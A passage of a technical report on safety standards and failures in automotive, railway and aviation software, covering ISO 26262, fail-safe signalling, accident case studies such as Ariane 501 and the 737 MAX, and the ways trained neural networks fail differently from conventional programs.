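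### Integrity levels for cars

Car designers can often rely on the driver to handle a failure. If power steering loses its assistance, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, and a car with a failing engine can usually roll to the roadside. But if a car steers itself into oncoming traffic, nobody has time to intervene, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

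The main standard for such malfunctions is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Engineers score each hazard on three things: how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would matter (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). Together, the scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. D is the strictest level, whereas in aviation the strictest is A.

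Engineers can add up the three numbers to find the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If the steering turns by itself at motorway speed, the injuries could be fatal (3), the situation is common (4) and the driver can hardly prevent a crash (3), so the total is 10 and the fault gets ASIL D. A fault that is just as deadly and uncontrollable, but relevant only in a rare situation (2), would total 8 and get ASIL B.

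The top severity class begins with life-threatening injury to one person, and a crash that kills ten people gets the same score. Using exposure and controllability is a bigger difference from aviation. Car software that handles a rare situation may get a lower level even though its failure would kill someone. In a driverless car, though, engineers can no longer rely on a human to control the hazard.

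Developers may also split a strict requirement between two parts. For instance, two parts developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement if they are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same program are not normally independent enough.

### The single-point fault metric

For hardware, ISO 26262 turns the idea of a single point of failure into a percentage. A single-point fault is a fault in a part that no safety mechanism covers and that leads directly to a hazard. A residual fault is one that slips past a safety mechanism which catches most faults of the part. The metric is

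SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

where λ_SPF is the rate of single-point faults, λ_RF the rate of residual faults and λ the total fault rate of each safety-related hardware element. The targets are at least 90 percent for ASIL B, 97 percent for C and 99 percent for D. ASIL A has no target.

Suppose a steering controller has three elements, and any fault in them could turn the wheels. Engineers express the fault rates in FIT (failures per billion hours).

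| Element | Total rate (FIT) | Dangerous faults missed, first design | Dangerous faults missed, with a supply monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, 99% covered by self-checks | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Position sensor, 99% covered by a comparison | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Power supply | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 600 | 105 | 6 |

The first design scores 1 − 105/600, or 82.5 percent, and misses even the ASIL B target. A monitor that catches 99 percent of supply faults raises the score to 1 − 6/600, or 99 percent, which just meets the ASIL D target. The remaining 6 FIT are also below the separate ASIL D target for random hardware failures, 10⁻⁸ per hour, although a full analysis would also count combinations of faults.

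The metric limits single-point faults but does not forbid them. In a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, a rate of 6 FIT would mean about 2.4 dangerous faults a year. An aircraft manufacturer could not justify a single catastrophic fault by showing that it made up only 1 percent of the total.

The metric counts only random hardware faults. A programming mistake has no λ to enter in the formula, so the controller would still score 99 percent if its program turned the wheels the wrong way after a particular sequence of inputs. A good score doesn't show whether the software is a single point of failure, which was one of the issues in the litigation over Toyota's electronic throttle. ISO 26262, like DO-178C, deals with programming mistakes through the development process, using reviews, tests and coverage measures that become stricter as the ASIL rises.

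### Hazards with nothing broken

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with its driving assistance switched on hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. US investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. The crash could therefore happen without any component breaking. The investigators also criticised the driver's overreliance on the automation and a design that permitted it.

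ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, so a second standard, ISO 21448, deals with cases like this. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and appeared in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022. It addresses foreseeable misuse by people and insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of the equipment. The flooded runway in the spoiler example would be an insufficiency of specification, because the program met its requirements. A camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun has an insufficiency of performance.

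An insufficiency causes harm only when something sets it off, which the standard calls a triggering condition. Engineers look for these conditions and then improve the function, restrict where drivers can use it, or add a warning that reaches the driver in time. They sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Developers can put known hazards into a test plan, but they have to search for unknown ones with road driving, simulation and analysis until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

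Redundancy can be as weak here as it is against software errors. A second camera of the same type protects against a broken lens, but the same low sun will blind both. Radar may help because it detects the pedestrian by a different method, provided that the software does not discard its warning when it conflicts with the camera data. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the 99 percent target because nobody can list every triggering condition and estimate how often each one occurs.

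The distinction mattered more once carmakers began using neural networks to interpret camera images. Borg and colleagues expected these networks to fail occasionally on new inputs, even when all the hardware was working.

### Railway signals and the safe side

On a railway, the worst outcome is usually a collision or a derailment, and the safe state is a stopped train. Signalling engineers designed equipment to default to that state long before they had computers. In a basic track circuit, a current flows along the rails of one section of track and holds up a relay at the other end. While the relay is up, the signal can show green. A train's axles short the circuit, the relay drops under its own weight and the signal turns red. A cut wire, flat battery or broken rail normally has the same effect.

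Fail-safe equipment can still be wrong. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails may insulate a train's wheels, so the current keeps flowing and the section looks empty. Stopping can also be wrong. In 1995 a burning metro train stopped in a tunnel in Baku, and nearly 300 people died.

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling safety, recognises three ways to achieve fail-safety:

- **Inherent:** one item does the job, and none of its credible failures is dangerous. The falling relay is the classic case.
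- **Reactive:** one item does the job, and a separate check detects a dangerous fault and forces a safe state quickly enough.
- **Composite:** at least two independent items do the job, and the system permits a train to move only if enough of them agree.

As with latent failures in aircraft, the speed of detection matters greatly in a composite system. Suppose two computers must agree, and each produces a dangerous wrong output at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The rate at which one fails and the other follows before the first failure is detected is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × *T*, where *T* is the detection time in hours. If the system detects a disagreement within a second, the rate is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. If a failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

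Railway engineers compare such figures with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a function may fail dangerously. The strictest safety integrity level, SIL 4, corresponds to rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ per hour. The computers whose failures go undetected for 1,000 hours have a rate 20 times the upper end of that range. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, EN 50129 also requires a system to stay safe after any credible single random hardware fault, whatever its probability.

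As in aviation, the numerical targets apply to random failures, and the development process has to control design errors. EN 50128 set out that process for railway software, with stricter combinations of techniques for higher safety integrity levels (SILs). EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, merging it with EN 50657, a related standard for software on trains. One technique developers can choose is to write a second, different program, but even SIL 4 does not always require it.

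### One processor in SACEM and proof on Line 14

Two railway systems in Paris relied on one version of the safety software, as this permission allowed. The first was SACEM, which began supervising trains on the RER line A in 1989 and let them run every two minutes instead of every two and a half. Its engineers used a single coded processor for the safety calculations rather than comparing two computers.

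A coded processor attaches a mathematical check to every value. In a simplified version, engineers choose a key, such as 97, and give each variable its own signature. The processor stores each value as 97 times the value, plus the signature. If *x* is 3 with signature 12, and *y* is 5 with signature 30, the processor stores them as 303 and 515. Their sum is 818, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. This remainder is the sum of the two signatures, which the engineers can calculate in advance without knowing the values.

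If a fault makes the processor subtract instead, the result is −212, and the remainder is 79. If it fetches another variable with signature 51, the remainder is 63. A small fail-safe circuit outside the processor cuts off the output unless the remainder is 42, so the train brakes in both cases. Real systems use a much larger key, so a random error is very unlikely to leave the right remainder. They also add a code that changes every cycle, which exposes old data. The method is a form of reactive fail-safety, and it can also catch some compiler errors.

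The signature check cannot catch a mistake in the program's logic. The engineers derive the expected signature from the program itself, so a program written to compute the wrong braking distance still produces the right signature when it runs as written. For SACEM, whose software had about 21,000 lines, the developers therefore used mathematical proof on the safety-critical part as well as testing.

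Matra Transport used the B method to develop software for Paris Metro Line 14, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Engineers using this method start with a mathematical model of what must always be true, such as that two trains never have permission to occupy the same stretch of track. They add detail in steps until the model is close to a program. At each step, software generates the statements they must prove to show that the new version still satisfies the previous one. Another tool then translates the final version into code.

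The developers reported about 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada code generated from it and 27,800 proofs. Computers completed most of the proofs automatically, and engineers guided the rest. The team found no errors in the proved software during later testing or early operation. In 2007 the safety software was reportedly still at version 1.0, with no bug found.

This is some of the best evidence that engineers can develop a conventional program well enough to stand alone, but it comes from one metro line, mostly as told by the people who built it. The proofs also depend on the model. If the model assumed better brakes than the trains had, the program could satisfy every proof and still let two trains collide. The system could also stop the trains whenever the coded processor detected a fault, so the software did not have to keep them moving through every failure.

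### What stopping makes possible

Railway engineers can use a comparator or coded processor to cut off an output that may be wrong. The trains then stop, and passengers arrive late. On an airliner that needs its flight computers to stay in the air, cutting off their output would cause a crash. The aircraft may be three hours from the nearest suitable runway, and it needs working flight control until it lands.

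A car falls between these cases. It can stop in seconds, but it may need working brakes, working steering and a safe place to do so. Driverless cars therefore need enough redundancy to reach the roadside, while aircraft need enough for the rest of the flight. Crewed spacecraft resemble aircraft during launch and re-entry, but in orbit they may have time for a restart.

| | Large aircraft | Crewed spacecraft | Cars | Railway signalling |
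|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death of the crew | Life-threatening or fatal injury | Collision or derailment |
| Safe state | None in flight | None in launch or re-entry; sometimes time to recover in orbit | Sometimes a stop at the roadside | Usually a stopped train |
| Software grades, strictest first | Levels A to E | ECSS categories A to D; NASA classes A to F | ASIL D to A, then quality management | SIL 4 to 1, then basic integrity |
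| Single hardware fault | May not cause a catastrophe | May not cause a catastrophe, with exemptions for structures; ECSS also excludes pairs | At ASIL D, uncovered faults limited to 1% of the total rate | May not be dangerous at SIL 3 or 4 |
| Error in every copy of a program | Rigorous development; different programs optional | NASA: tolerate it, recover in time or obtain a variance. ECSS: category A if there is no backup | Rigorous development; ISO 21448 for insufficiencies | Rigorous development, sometimes with proof |

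## When has conventional software defeated its own backups?

Since 1996, a rocket, three kinds of airliner and an air traffic control system have failed despite their redundancy. Only the Boeing 737 MAX failure, which killed 346 people in two crashes, was catastrophic in the aviation sense. The other failures did less harm, but they show more clearly how a backup can share the weakness of the system it protects.

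### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, without a crew. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured its attitude and motion. The main computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both units shut down. The rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself about 4,000 metres above the launch site.

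*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, traces the failure to the conversion of a single number. A routine for aligning the units before launch calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, and the program converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly. On Ariane 5 the value grew too large, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction.

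The specification required a unit to report any exception, store the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit followed within one 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the air loads tore off the boosters.

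A third identical unit would have shut down too. The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, but here it switched off two healthy units. The alignment routine had no use after lift-off, so the rocket could have flown on if the units had ignored the exception and kept sending their best estimates. The routine was still running only because Ariane 4 had once needed it to restart a countdown after a late hold, and the project had kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

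Engineers had looked for this kind of overflow and identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. Tests written from the specification therefore did not have to include it.

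The project also ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, but with software models in place of the real inertial units. It had originally planned to connect the real units but dropped that plan in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the reasons technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure.

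In response, ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* says that engineers should switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, run complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible, and never allow a sensor to stop sending its best available data. It also recommends that the programme reverse its general attitude and assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

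### The UK flight plan failure

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the primary and backup computers that process flight plans for UK air traffic control. NATS, the company that provides the service, receives the plans through Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. NATS's software has to extract the part of each route that crosses UK airspace.

The plan contained two waypoints with the same code, DVL. One was Deauville in France, which the aircraft would reach shortly after leaving UK airspace, and the other was Devils Lake in North Dakota, which it would pass hours before entering. The program had found the point where the flight entered UK airspace and was searching the airline's original plan for a point at or beyond the exit. It looked for Deauville by its code and found Devils Lake. This put the exit before the entry, so there was no valid UK section to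 extract.

The primary system raised a critical exception and stopped. The backup then received the same flight plan, applied the same logic and stopped too. The software had processed more than 15 million plans in five years without this combination occurring, according to a NATS statement in British Aviation Group's *NATS report into air traffic control incident details root cause*. Staff had to process plans much more slowly by hand. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights, and iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* cites a reported cost to them of over £100 million.

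NATS (2023) reported that safety was maintained throughout. Like a railway, air traffic control has something close to a safe state, because controllers can limit the number of aircraft they accept. Stopping was also better than showing controllers a wrong route, but the program could have set the one bad plan aside for a person to examine and processed the rest. As on Ariane, most of the damage came from how the software responded to an exception. NATS had a fix in place within ten days.

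### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. According to *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019), this spared the company a new type certification and extra pilot training. The aircraft had two sensors for angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

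On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots trimmed it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, two classes below catastrophic. The single-failure rule applies only to catastrophic conditions, so it allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing followed FAA guidance that they would react within three seconds, and it did not study repeated false activations. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Indonesian investigators concluded these assumptions were wrong. Cranfield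 University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the investigators' final report listed reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors.

The program did what its requirements specified on both flights. It would have passed more tests against those requirements, and a second, differently written program reading the same sensor would also have pushed the nose down. The mistake was in the safety assessment, which did not classify the failure as catastrophic. If it had, Boeing could not have relied on one sensor.

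Regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors before acting, as World of Aviation reported. If they disagree, MCAS stays off, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without it. It also now activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

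### Qantas 72

The Airbus A330 had three sources of angle-of-attack data and compared them. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief, false values, or spikes. The other two units worked correctly throughout. Two minutes after the spikes began, the flight control computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

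The computers normally averaged two of the three angle-of-attack values. If one value deviated too far from the others, they used the last valid figure for 1.2 seconds, long enough to ignore a single spike, and then returned to live data. According to FlightGlobal, investigators found that this method could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the second could arrive just as the computers began to accept new values. If the two sensors in use read 2 and 50 degrees at that moment, their average of 26 degrees would indicate an imminent stall, and the computers would lower the nose to prevent it.

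All the primary flight control computers used this method, so switching from one to another gave no protection. The two healthy units agreed, so software that took the middle of the three values would have rejected the spike and avoided the upset.

Airbus's assessment of the design in the early 1990s did not fully consider the effects of frequent spikes, according to the investigators' findings in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. The accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to a finding quoted in Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. A test programme lasts thousands of hours, so flight testing was very unlikely to reveal the problem.

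Airbus first gave crews a new procedure for switching off a faulty unit. It then introduced an interim software change and redesigned the algorithm, which satisfied the ATSB. The investigators never found out what made the unit send spikes. Airbus could still correct the flight control software, because it should have tolerated false data from one unit whatever the cause.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

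On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the official record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. Preliminary information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, suggests that the plane pitched down while control was passing between its two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

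Four weeks later Airbus told operators that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) says that earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected, which points to the new software even though the trigger was physical. High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

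Engineers have long known about such upsets, and Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes three of the usual protections. Memory can correct some errors itself. Redundant channels can outvote the one with the flipped bit. Programs can also keep three copies of each critical value and restore a damaged copy from the others, as Daniels and colleagues did for the Airbus A380's landing gear. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function with too little software protection and no cross-check by the other channels, but says this is a guess. Airbus and the US investigators have not explained how a wrong command got past the separately written monitor program inside the ELAC.

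L104 was a safety upgrade intended to make the aircraft more tolerant of faults. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among the changes meant to keep flight envelope protection available. One such change, described in Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), limits how far the nose can rise after a failure has disabled the normal protections. However, L104 seems to have introduced a new fault, which Littlewood had warned could happen with even small software changes.

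On 28 November, Airbus, EASA and the FAA told airlines to return affected aircraft to the previous software version, L103+, before their next flight. The work took about three hours per aircraft. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 on the US register needed the change. The FAA feared an uncommanded elevator movement violent enough to break the structure and prevent continued safe flight and landing.

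The redundancy did not fail completely, since the aircraft recovered within seconds. But both of its ELACs ran L104, as did those on thousands of other aircraft. The cause is also less certain than in the older cases. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. The directive keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to fit other approved ELACs besides L103+.

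### The dispute over Toyota's throttles

In the late 2000s many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. The US road safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. NASA's engineers had access to 280,000 lines of code, according to WardsAuto, and the two agencies bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation to try to trigger a fault. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The known mechanical causes were sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats.

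Officials presented this as clearing the electronics. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of Toyota, objected that NASA had found conditions in which the throttle could open against the driver's command without the system recording a fault code. NASA's engineers had acknowledged that failing to find a cause did not rule one out.

In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a fatal crash in 2007, the plaintiffs' expert Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined the source code, testified in 2013 that a single flipped bit could stop one task in the throttle program. He said the same task also ran several of the fail-safes, so the throttle could stay open with nothing to close it, which would make the task a single point of failure. Toyota denied that its software was to blame. The jury found against the company and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before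 the jury could consider punitive damages.

NASA looked for evidence that the electronics had caused real incidents and found none, while Barr described how they could cause one, so the two sides do not directly contradict each other. The experts had no recording of the task stopping in the car that crashed, so the verdict does not settle whether the electronics caused the crash.

### Common causes

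The table leaves out Toyota because there is no agreed cause to classify. The other cases mostly fall under more than one heading.

| Case | Identical copies | Single sensor | Wrong requirement or assumption | Unforeseen input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Both inertial units | No | Values would stay within range; any exception should stop the unit | Faster horizontal motion |
| UK flight planning | Primary and backup | No | One unusable plan should stop the system | Two waypoints with one code |
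| 737 MAX | Not the cause | Yes | Pilots would respond correctly within three seconds | No; sensor failures were foreseeable |
| Qantas 72 | Same filter in all primary computers | Three units, but false data from one was enough | Ignoring data for 1.2 seconds would remove spikes | Spikes 1.2 seconds apart |
| A320 | L104 in both ELACs | No | Not published | No; radiation is a known hazard |

Conventional software has therefore been a single point of failure. In the four cases with a known cause, the failures came mainly from requirements and assumptions, which limits how much dissimilar programs could have helped. A second team might by luck have stored Ariane's horizontal value in a larger format and avoided the overflow, but a program written to the same specification would still have shut down after any other exception. MCAS would have benefited more from a second sensor than from a second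 program.

In those four cases, investigators could also identify the problem in terms engineers could act on. Ariane's investigators recovered both inertial units, read their memories, found the instruction responsible and reproduced the failure in simulation. For the 737 MAX and Qantas 72, the fault was a rule that engineers could read, rewrite and check against the conditions that had defeated the old version. The mechanism of the A320 fault is still unpublished, but Airbus could identify the software version and return to the previous one.

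Investigators may not find the fault, though. In the Toyota dispute, two groups of experts studied the same throttle system with access to its code and disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

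## How does a trained network fail differently from a program?

In the accidents with a known cause, engineers could find the rule that had failed because someone had written it down. Aviation's assurance methods depend on written rules, but a trained network has few of them. These methods require people to specify behaviour explicitly and trace it down to the source code, according to AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from an industry project that included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA.

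The table compares the invented spoiler program with the runway alignment network that Paul and colleagues describe. The network is small, with 128 input pixels, 32 units in three layers, two outputs and about 2,300 weights. A difference of kind is one that more careful development will not remove.

| Property | Spoiler program | Runway alignment network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirements | Engineers write down when the spoilers must extend | Engineers write down the accuracy they need, and labelled images supply the rest | Kind |
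| Traceability | The "armed" condition leads back to one requirement | A weight on one pixel can affect both outputs | Kind |
| Structural coverage | Takes four tests and can expose a leftover test switch | May take one image and exposes nothing comparable | Kind |
| Location of a fault | Often one line | Usually spread over many weights | Degree |
| Small change in the input | Matters near the written wheel-speed limit | May matter anywhere | Degree |
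| Unexpected conditions | On a flooded runway, the spoilers may stay down | At night, the estimate may be far off | Degree |
| Self-diagnosis | Can reject an impossible wheel speed if someone writes the check | Returns two numbers for any image | Degree |
| Correction | Change a condition and retest what depends on it | Retrain, after which any output may change | Degree |

### What the requirements leave out

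Engineers do write requirements for networks. TaxiNet, for example, estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a wing camera. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft should always track the centre line to within 1.5 metres, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A programmer could not write code from that requirement, because it does not specify which patterns of pixels are a centre line.

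Low-level requirements fill this gap for the spoilers, and the labelled images fill it for a network. If the images include no wet runways, part of the specification is missing, but there is no blank paragraph to alert a reviewer. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give this dependence on data as one reason why current aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning.

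Developers can record which images and training run produced a network, but they cannot trace a requirement to the weights that implement it. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) explains that models often have millions of parameters and that different inputs activate different subsets of them, so nobody can isolate the effect of one parameter on the output.

### Why one test can cover a whole network

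The code that runs a network repeatedly multiplies, adds, and replaces negative sums with zero. Every image passes through all of these few instructions, so testing one image gives complete statement coverage.

The check for a negative sum is a decision, but the same line of code runs for all 32 units, and an ordinary image makes some sums positive and others negative. That image therefore completes decision coverage too, and it satisfies MC/DC because the decision has only one condition. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage.

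In the spoiler program, incomplete code coverage exposed a forgotten test switch because the unintended behaviour had its own condition in the code. A network's unintended behaviour uses the same instructions and weights as its correct behaviour, so full coverage cannot reveal it, or a shortage of data, as Cofer (2023) also points out.

Researchers have tried counting units instead of lines. The simplest criterion requires each unit to be active in at least one test, which a handful of training images can achieve. The strictest would require testing every combination of active and inactive units. This small network has up to 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion, and a network with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Criteria modelled on MC/DC fall in between and examine how units in one layer affect those in the next. They can help testers find defects, but a pair of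 units does not correspond to a requirement, so covering it does not show that the network meets its requirements.

### How a network goes wrong with nothing broken

A network can give a dangerous answer while its hardware and code work as designed, which ISO 21448 would class as an insufficiency. One cause is a gap in the training data. Paul and colleagues report that a network trained only on afternoon images had an error score (the sum of the mean squared errors of its two outputs) of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. The runway and camera position were the same, and testing only on afternoon images would not have revealed the problem.

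Conditions may also change after training, which engineers call distribution shift. An airport might repaint its runway, or an airline might fit a different camera. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) imitated such a change with about 110,000 runway images from five flight simulators and virtual globes. A runway detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. The alignment network's images also came from X-Plane, and from a single runway, so its good daytime scores are weak evidence that it would work at real airports.

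A network trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers. If nobody has marked a pedestrian in a training image, training pushes the network towards treating that pedestrian as background. The same omission in a test image makes a correct detection count as a false alarm. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports expert checks of samples from two widely used driving datasets. The original labels missed 11.1 percent of visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5 percent in KITTI.

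The KITTI figure overstates how careless the labelling was, because the dataset's creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled. When the researchers counted only larger objects that most annotators agreed on, the missing labels came to 3.6 percent of the original total in Cityscapes and 2.4 percent in KITTI. However, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that correcting a dataset with poor-quality annotations can introduce more errors than it removes.

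Networks can also learn cues that just happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a simulation in which TaxiNet steered an aircraft off the runway. When researchers covered a runway marking with a patch and repeated the run, the aircraft completed it. The network had apparently mistaken the marking for the centre line. Engineers may struggle to guess which features matter, since a tyre mark on the runway had made almost no difference in earlier tests of another version of TaxiNet.

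In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether SparseDrive, a network that plans a car's path, relies on accidental cues. They removed one detected road user at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. On average, road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not. But in individual frames, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one did. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the usual accuracy measures by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem would not have shown up in them. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes such shortcuts as an open challenge for driving networks.

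### Small disturbances, natural and hostile

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) measured how much a driving planner's decisions depend on meaningless details of the camera image. Shifting each image by one pixel changed between 0.9 and 1.3 percent of the decisions on three driving datasets. At moments when the planner's decision was changing anyway, the shift changed the decision on about 10 percent of frames in two datasets and 23 percent in the third.

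In any system that chooses between actions, a small change in input can sometimes switch the action. A spoiler program switches at some exact wheel speed, and a conversion like Ariane's works at 32,767 but fails at 32,768. Engineers can find those limits in the code and test on either side of them, but nobody has a list of the images at which a network will change its answer.

Whether a network fails also depends on the type of disturbance. In one driving simulator, a driving-assistance system completed every run with clean images or Poisson noise (the graininess of a dim photograph), but only 86 percent of runs with Gaussian noise, a different pattern of random speckle (*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, 2025).

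Errors in single images do not reliably predict crashes. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that a badly degraded object detector was neither necessary nor sufficient for the whole system to fail. Even under the worst disturbance, the detector found nearby vehicles 94 percent of the time, but during real runs it briefly lost vehicles and found them again between frames. An average over separate images hides this flicker, which can make a planner brake and release. Engineers therefore need closed-loop tests as well as accuracy scores.

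A hostile disturbance differs from noise because someone searches for an input on which the network does badly. A network might pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail on one chosen pattern. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that changes people can barely see may make a network fail completely.

Attacks can target lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as cameras. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tested six lidar-based detectors by moving, adding or deleting points in their data. In one setting, the PointPillars detector was more sensitive to added points than to missing ones.

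### Confident wrong answers

The alignment network returns a distance and an angle without any measure of how reliable they are. Image classifiers usually attach a confidence percentage to each answer, but that percentage can be misleading.

Suppose a network can answer only "runway" or "no runway", and gives a photograph of a motorway raw scores of 6 and 0. The usual formula, called softmax, turns them into a probability for "runway" of

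e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁰) ≈ 0.998.

The formula has to divide 100 percent between the available answers. It compares them with each other and does not measure whether the photograph resembles anything in the training data, so a network can assign 99.8 percent confidence to an answer about an image unlike any it was trained on.

In a benchmark that Forsberg and colleagues summarise, four other methods gave more useful confidence values than softmax, but none was best in every respect. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers and also more correct ones. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that measures of the uncertainty of a network used to taxi an aircraft were worse at identifying dangerous situations than a separate detector trained on examples of the aircraft leaving the runway.

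### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful computers and then transfer them to smaller flight computers. They may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or the new processor may add numbers in a different order. The order can change the result because computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1.

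Rounding differences within a network are usually tiny, but they can change a decision that was already close. Software that prepares images can cause larger differences, because two programs may resize the same photograph with sampling points half a pixel apart. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, a half-pixel resampling difference changed between 0.5 and 1 percent of the planner's decisions.

EASA and the aircraft vision developer Daedalean (2021) concluded that developers must make sure that transferring a trained network to another computer does not invalidate its performance guarantees. This mechanism is easier to control than the others because engineers can run the same images on both computers and compare the results. Conventional software has the same problem when developers change its compiler or processor.

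Physical faults are also possible. Forsberg and colleagues note that the processors used for large networks are often vulnerable to flipped bits because of their large memories. Developers can use the same protections as for conventional software.

### Finding a fault and correcting it

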